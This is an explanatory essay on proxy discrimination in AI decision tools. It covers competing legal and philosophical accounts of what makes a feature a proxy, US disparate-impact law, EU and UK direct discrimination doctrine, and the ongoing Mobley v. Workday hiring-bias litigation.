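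The regression had an advantage because the researchers specified the type of rule to fit and how noisy the examples were. People given 80 rows of numbers might do no better than the language models, but the researchers didn't test this. The comparison is still useful because an organisation could use the regression instead of a language model.

Wu and Xiao leave open whether any particular use of a proxy is lawful or fair. Relying on a feature that predicts nothing is hard to defend under any legal test, but relying on a feature only as much as the evidence supports can still be unlawful.

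### What makes a feature a proxy

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts existing accounts of proxies into three kinds and uses two cases to show how they differ. In the first, a lender's algorithm uses postcodes to predict repayment and, as a result, turns down more Black and Latino applicants, though nobody intended this. In the second, adapted from Prince and Schwarcz's Facebook example, members of a support group for people with a genetic disease pay higher prices.

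| Account | A feature is a proxy when | Postcode | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | It predicts the outcome because of its link with the protected trait | Disputed | Yes |
| Historical | Past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does | Yes | No |
| Intentional | Somebody chose it in order to select by the protected trait | No | No |

Prince and Schwarcz hold the statistical account, which treats proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others, and it is proxy discrimination if the practice is useful to the organisation partly because it has that effect. Hellman objects that this account does not cover the postcode case, because postcodes also reflect wealth and income and would still predict repayment if the lender knew each applicant's race.

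That objection depends on how one reads the definition. Hellman takes it to cover features that are useful *only* because of their link with the protected trait, but Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". On their wording, a postcode counts if some of its predictive power comes through race and the lender has no better data that would capture it. However, the definition sets no threshold, and in a model with thousands of features, almost every one may get a little of its predictive power from a link with a protected trait. In the insurance example, the group accounted for €120 of the €220 gap, which is clearly a large part, but it is much less clear how to treat €2 out of €102.

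The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds a historical account of proxies, in which the chain of causes linking a proxy to a group must begin with discrimination against that group. Postcodes qualify because discrimination helped determine who lives where. Membership of a support group for a genetic disease doesn't qualify, because people with the disease would seek each other out even in a society that had always treated them fairly. Critics can object that charging the support group's members more has much the same effect as charging people more for having the gene.

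The US Supreme Court required intent in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. If intent is required, almost no proxy that a model learns on its own will count as discrimination, because the developer trained it only to predict accurately.

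Hellman argues that the ordinary meaning of "proxy" can't settle which account is right, because people use the word in all three ways. The question is whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected trait. The answer depends on why the law protects some traits and not others, and on whether discrimination requires a person to act for a certain reason or only that the trait cause the treatment.

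Hellman herself thinks that it is enough for the trait to cause the treatment, and that the law protects traits such as race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds tends to demean them. On this view, a feature is a proxy if the trait helps cause the decision through that feature and using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the trait. Marking down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's recruiting tool did, meets both conditions. Postcodes are a less clear case, but they plausibly qualify because many people associate them with the history of refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods. A university's preference for applicants whose parents had no degree does not qualify, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students.

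This account works best for features with a well-known social meaning. Many of the signals that AI models find, such as a mix of greys in an X-ray or a combination of 270 browsing habits, have no such meaning. Nobody would recognise their use as demeaning, although they can reveal race or sex more accurately than a postcode does. Hellman could reply that the law can still deal with these signals as disparate impact. The paper also doesn't defend its two premises, which come from Hellman's earlier work.

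### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating somebody worse because of a protected trait, while disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. Disparate treatment generally requires either intent to discriminate or open use of the trait, so plaintiffs who challenge an AI model's proxies usually have to argue disparate impact.

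Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination by race and sex, a disparate-impact case has three stages, and audits can supply evidence for each:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity. A comparison of selection rates can establish the disparity, and a paired-input test can help identify the feature responsible.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. This is where it matters whether the feature predicts good work in its own right.
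3. The applicants can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less disparity. A retrained or corrected model with similar accuracy could be such an alternative.

Age claims are harder to win, because the employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes an April 2025 executive order that directed federal agencies away from disparate-impact theory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, deleted its guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for adverse impact. In a July 2025 memorandum, the Attorney General told organisations with federal funding that it is unlawful to choose neutral criteria as proxies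 in order to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Hellman cites the memorandum as a sign of how the government now views proxies. The memorandum emphasises intention, so it would apply to a university that deliberately uses a proxy to increase diversity but not to a lender whose model finds one unprompted.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, however. Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and individuals can still sue.

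Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Other rules, such as New York City's Local Law 144, concern evidence more than liability.

### Direct discrimination in the EU and UK

European law makes a similar distinction, between direct and indirect discrimination, but draws the line elsewhere. Direct discrimination doesn't have to be intentional, and an organisation generally can't justify it. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the organisation has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether a feature counts as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

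Predictive value is no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

In a 2023 article, the legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argued that algorithms can discriminate directly. With Hilde Weerts, they developed part of that argument into a test. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose that a claimant should show two things:

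- **Proxy capacity:** the feature is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex.
- **Proxy use:** the feature had a significant influence on the decision and led to worse treatment.

Meeting the second condition is close to showing that a model relied on the attribute. The first condition is much stricter than showing that the attribute is recoverable. British courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone disadvantaged by the feature must have the protected characteristic. The standard example is a council that let people of state retirement age swim for free when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men were disadvantaged by the difference, so the policy was direct sex discrimination even though most men were unaffected.

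By this standard, marking down graduates of an all-women's college would probably be direct discrimination. Charging more for a city address in the insurance example would not be, because a fifth of the city drivers belong to group 2. The insurer could try to justify those prices under the rules on indirect discrimination.

A combination of features can also qualify. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, having attended it doesn't reveal a person's sex, but having attended it and being over a certain age does.

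A perfect match in the data is not enough to show that a feature is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. In a widely used set of American census records, all 23 people born in Laos were listed as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would treat country of birth as inextricably linked to race, partly because the group is so small. The Court of Justice has also held that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues suggest asking whether the feature would have been different but for the protected characteristic.

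This account's main weakness is that it excludes most of the proxies that AI models use. A model that combines fifteen clues to identify a person's sex with 95% accuracy would fail the exact-correspondence test, because one guess in twenty is wrong. Treating every statistical link as direct discrimination would include too many proxies, and organisations could then justify almost none of them. The Court of Justice has sometimes been more flexible than the British courts. It held, for example, that a ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief at work may be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, although some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent, and warn against treating a model that passes their test as free of discrimination.

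The EU AI Act's new provision on sensitive data helps organisations look for bias, but equality law still determines whether the bias they find is unlawful.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on these questions is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants because of race, age and disability. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

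So far the rulings have concerned who can sue, whom they can sue and what they can allege. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated some of the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under that law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

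The question of proxies arose in an order of 22 June 2026, in a case where one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges disability discrimination. The complaint states that hiring algorithms can rely on "proxy indicators of illness or health-related limitations", including medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Duane Morris, a law firm that represents employers, lists employment gaps among the alleged indicators and describes the disabilities as asthma and a history of cancer.

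Lin let the claim go forward on narrow grounds. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday objected that Hughes lacked permission to add new theories of proxy discrimination, but Lin found that an earlier order had granted it. Workday didn't argue in this motion that the allegations were too weak, so the order doesn't establish that employment gaps are proxies for disability or that Workday's tools use them. Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

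Workday replies that its tools look only at qualifications. That may accurately describe their design, but it doesn't answer a claim about proxies. A tool that compares a résumé with a job posting may calculate experience from employment dates, and those dates reveal any gap in employment. To test whether a gap affects the tool's output, an auditor could give it pairs of résumés with the same skills and total experience, one with a year's gap and one without.

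If the tool did score the résumé with the gap lower, the accounts of proxies would still lead to different conclusions. On Prince and Schwarcz's account, the answer would depend on whether gaps predict poor performance partly because they reveal illness, or only because skills go out of date. On the intentional account, the gap would not be a proxy unless somebody chose it to exclude disabled people. On Hellman's, penalizing the gap would probably be a weaker case than refusing to hire wheelchair users, because people also have gaps from raising children or losing a job. For the same reason, the gap would fail the British test of exact correspondence. Under US disability law, however, an employer may have to justify a criterion that tends to screen out disabled people even if many others fail it too.

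The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the legal standard at that stage was low. Mobley had to allege a unified policy, in this case the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs also want the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

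Workday opposed both in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company told the court that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that it made none of the hiring decisions. It said that, of the three features in dispute, Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. It also said that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them.

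Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age collective. Applying through Workday's software doesn't prove that one of its AI features assessed the application, so the plaintiffs need records of which features each employer had switched on and which applicants those features scored.

The same records would determine what an audit could show. A disparate-impact claim is about a pattern across many applicants, and a single rejection isn't enough to establish that pattern. If employers configured the features differently, test results for one configuration might not apply to the others. Pooling scored and unscored applicants could also hide a disparity or create a false one.

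If the court grants Workday's motion to break up the age collective, the people who joined would have to pursue their claims individually. Mills reports that the hearing on that motion is scheduled for 9 March 2027.
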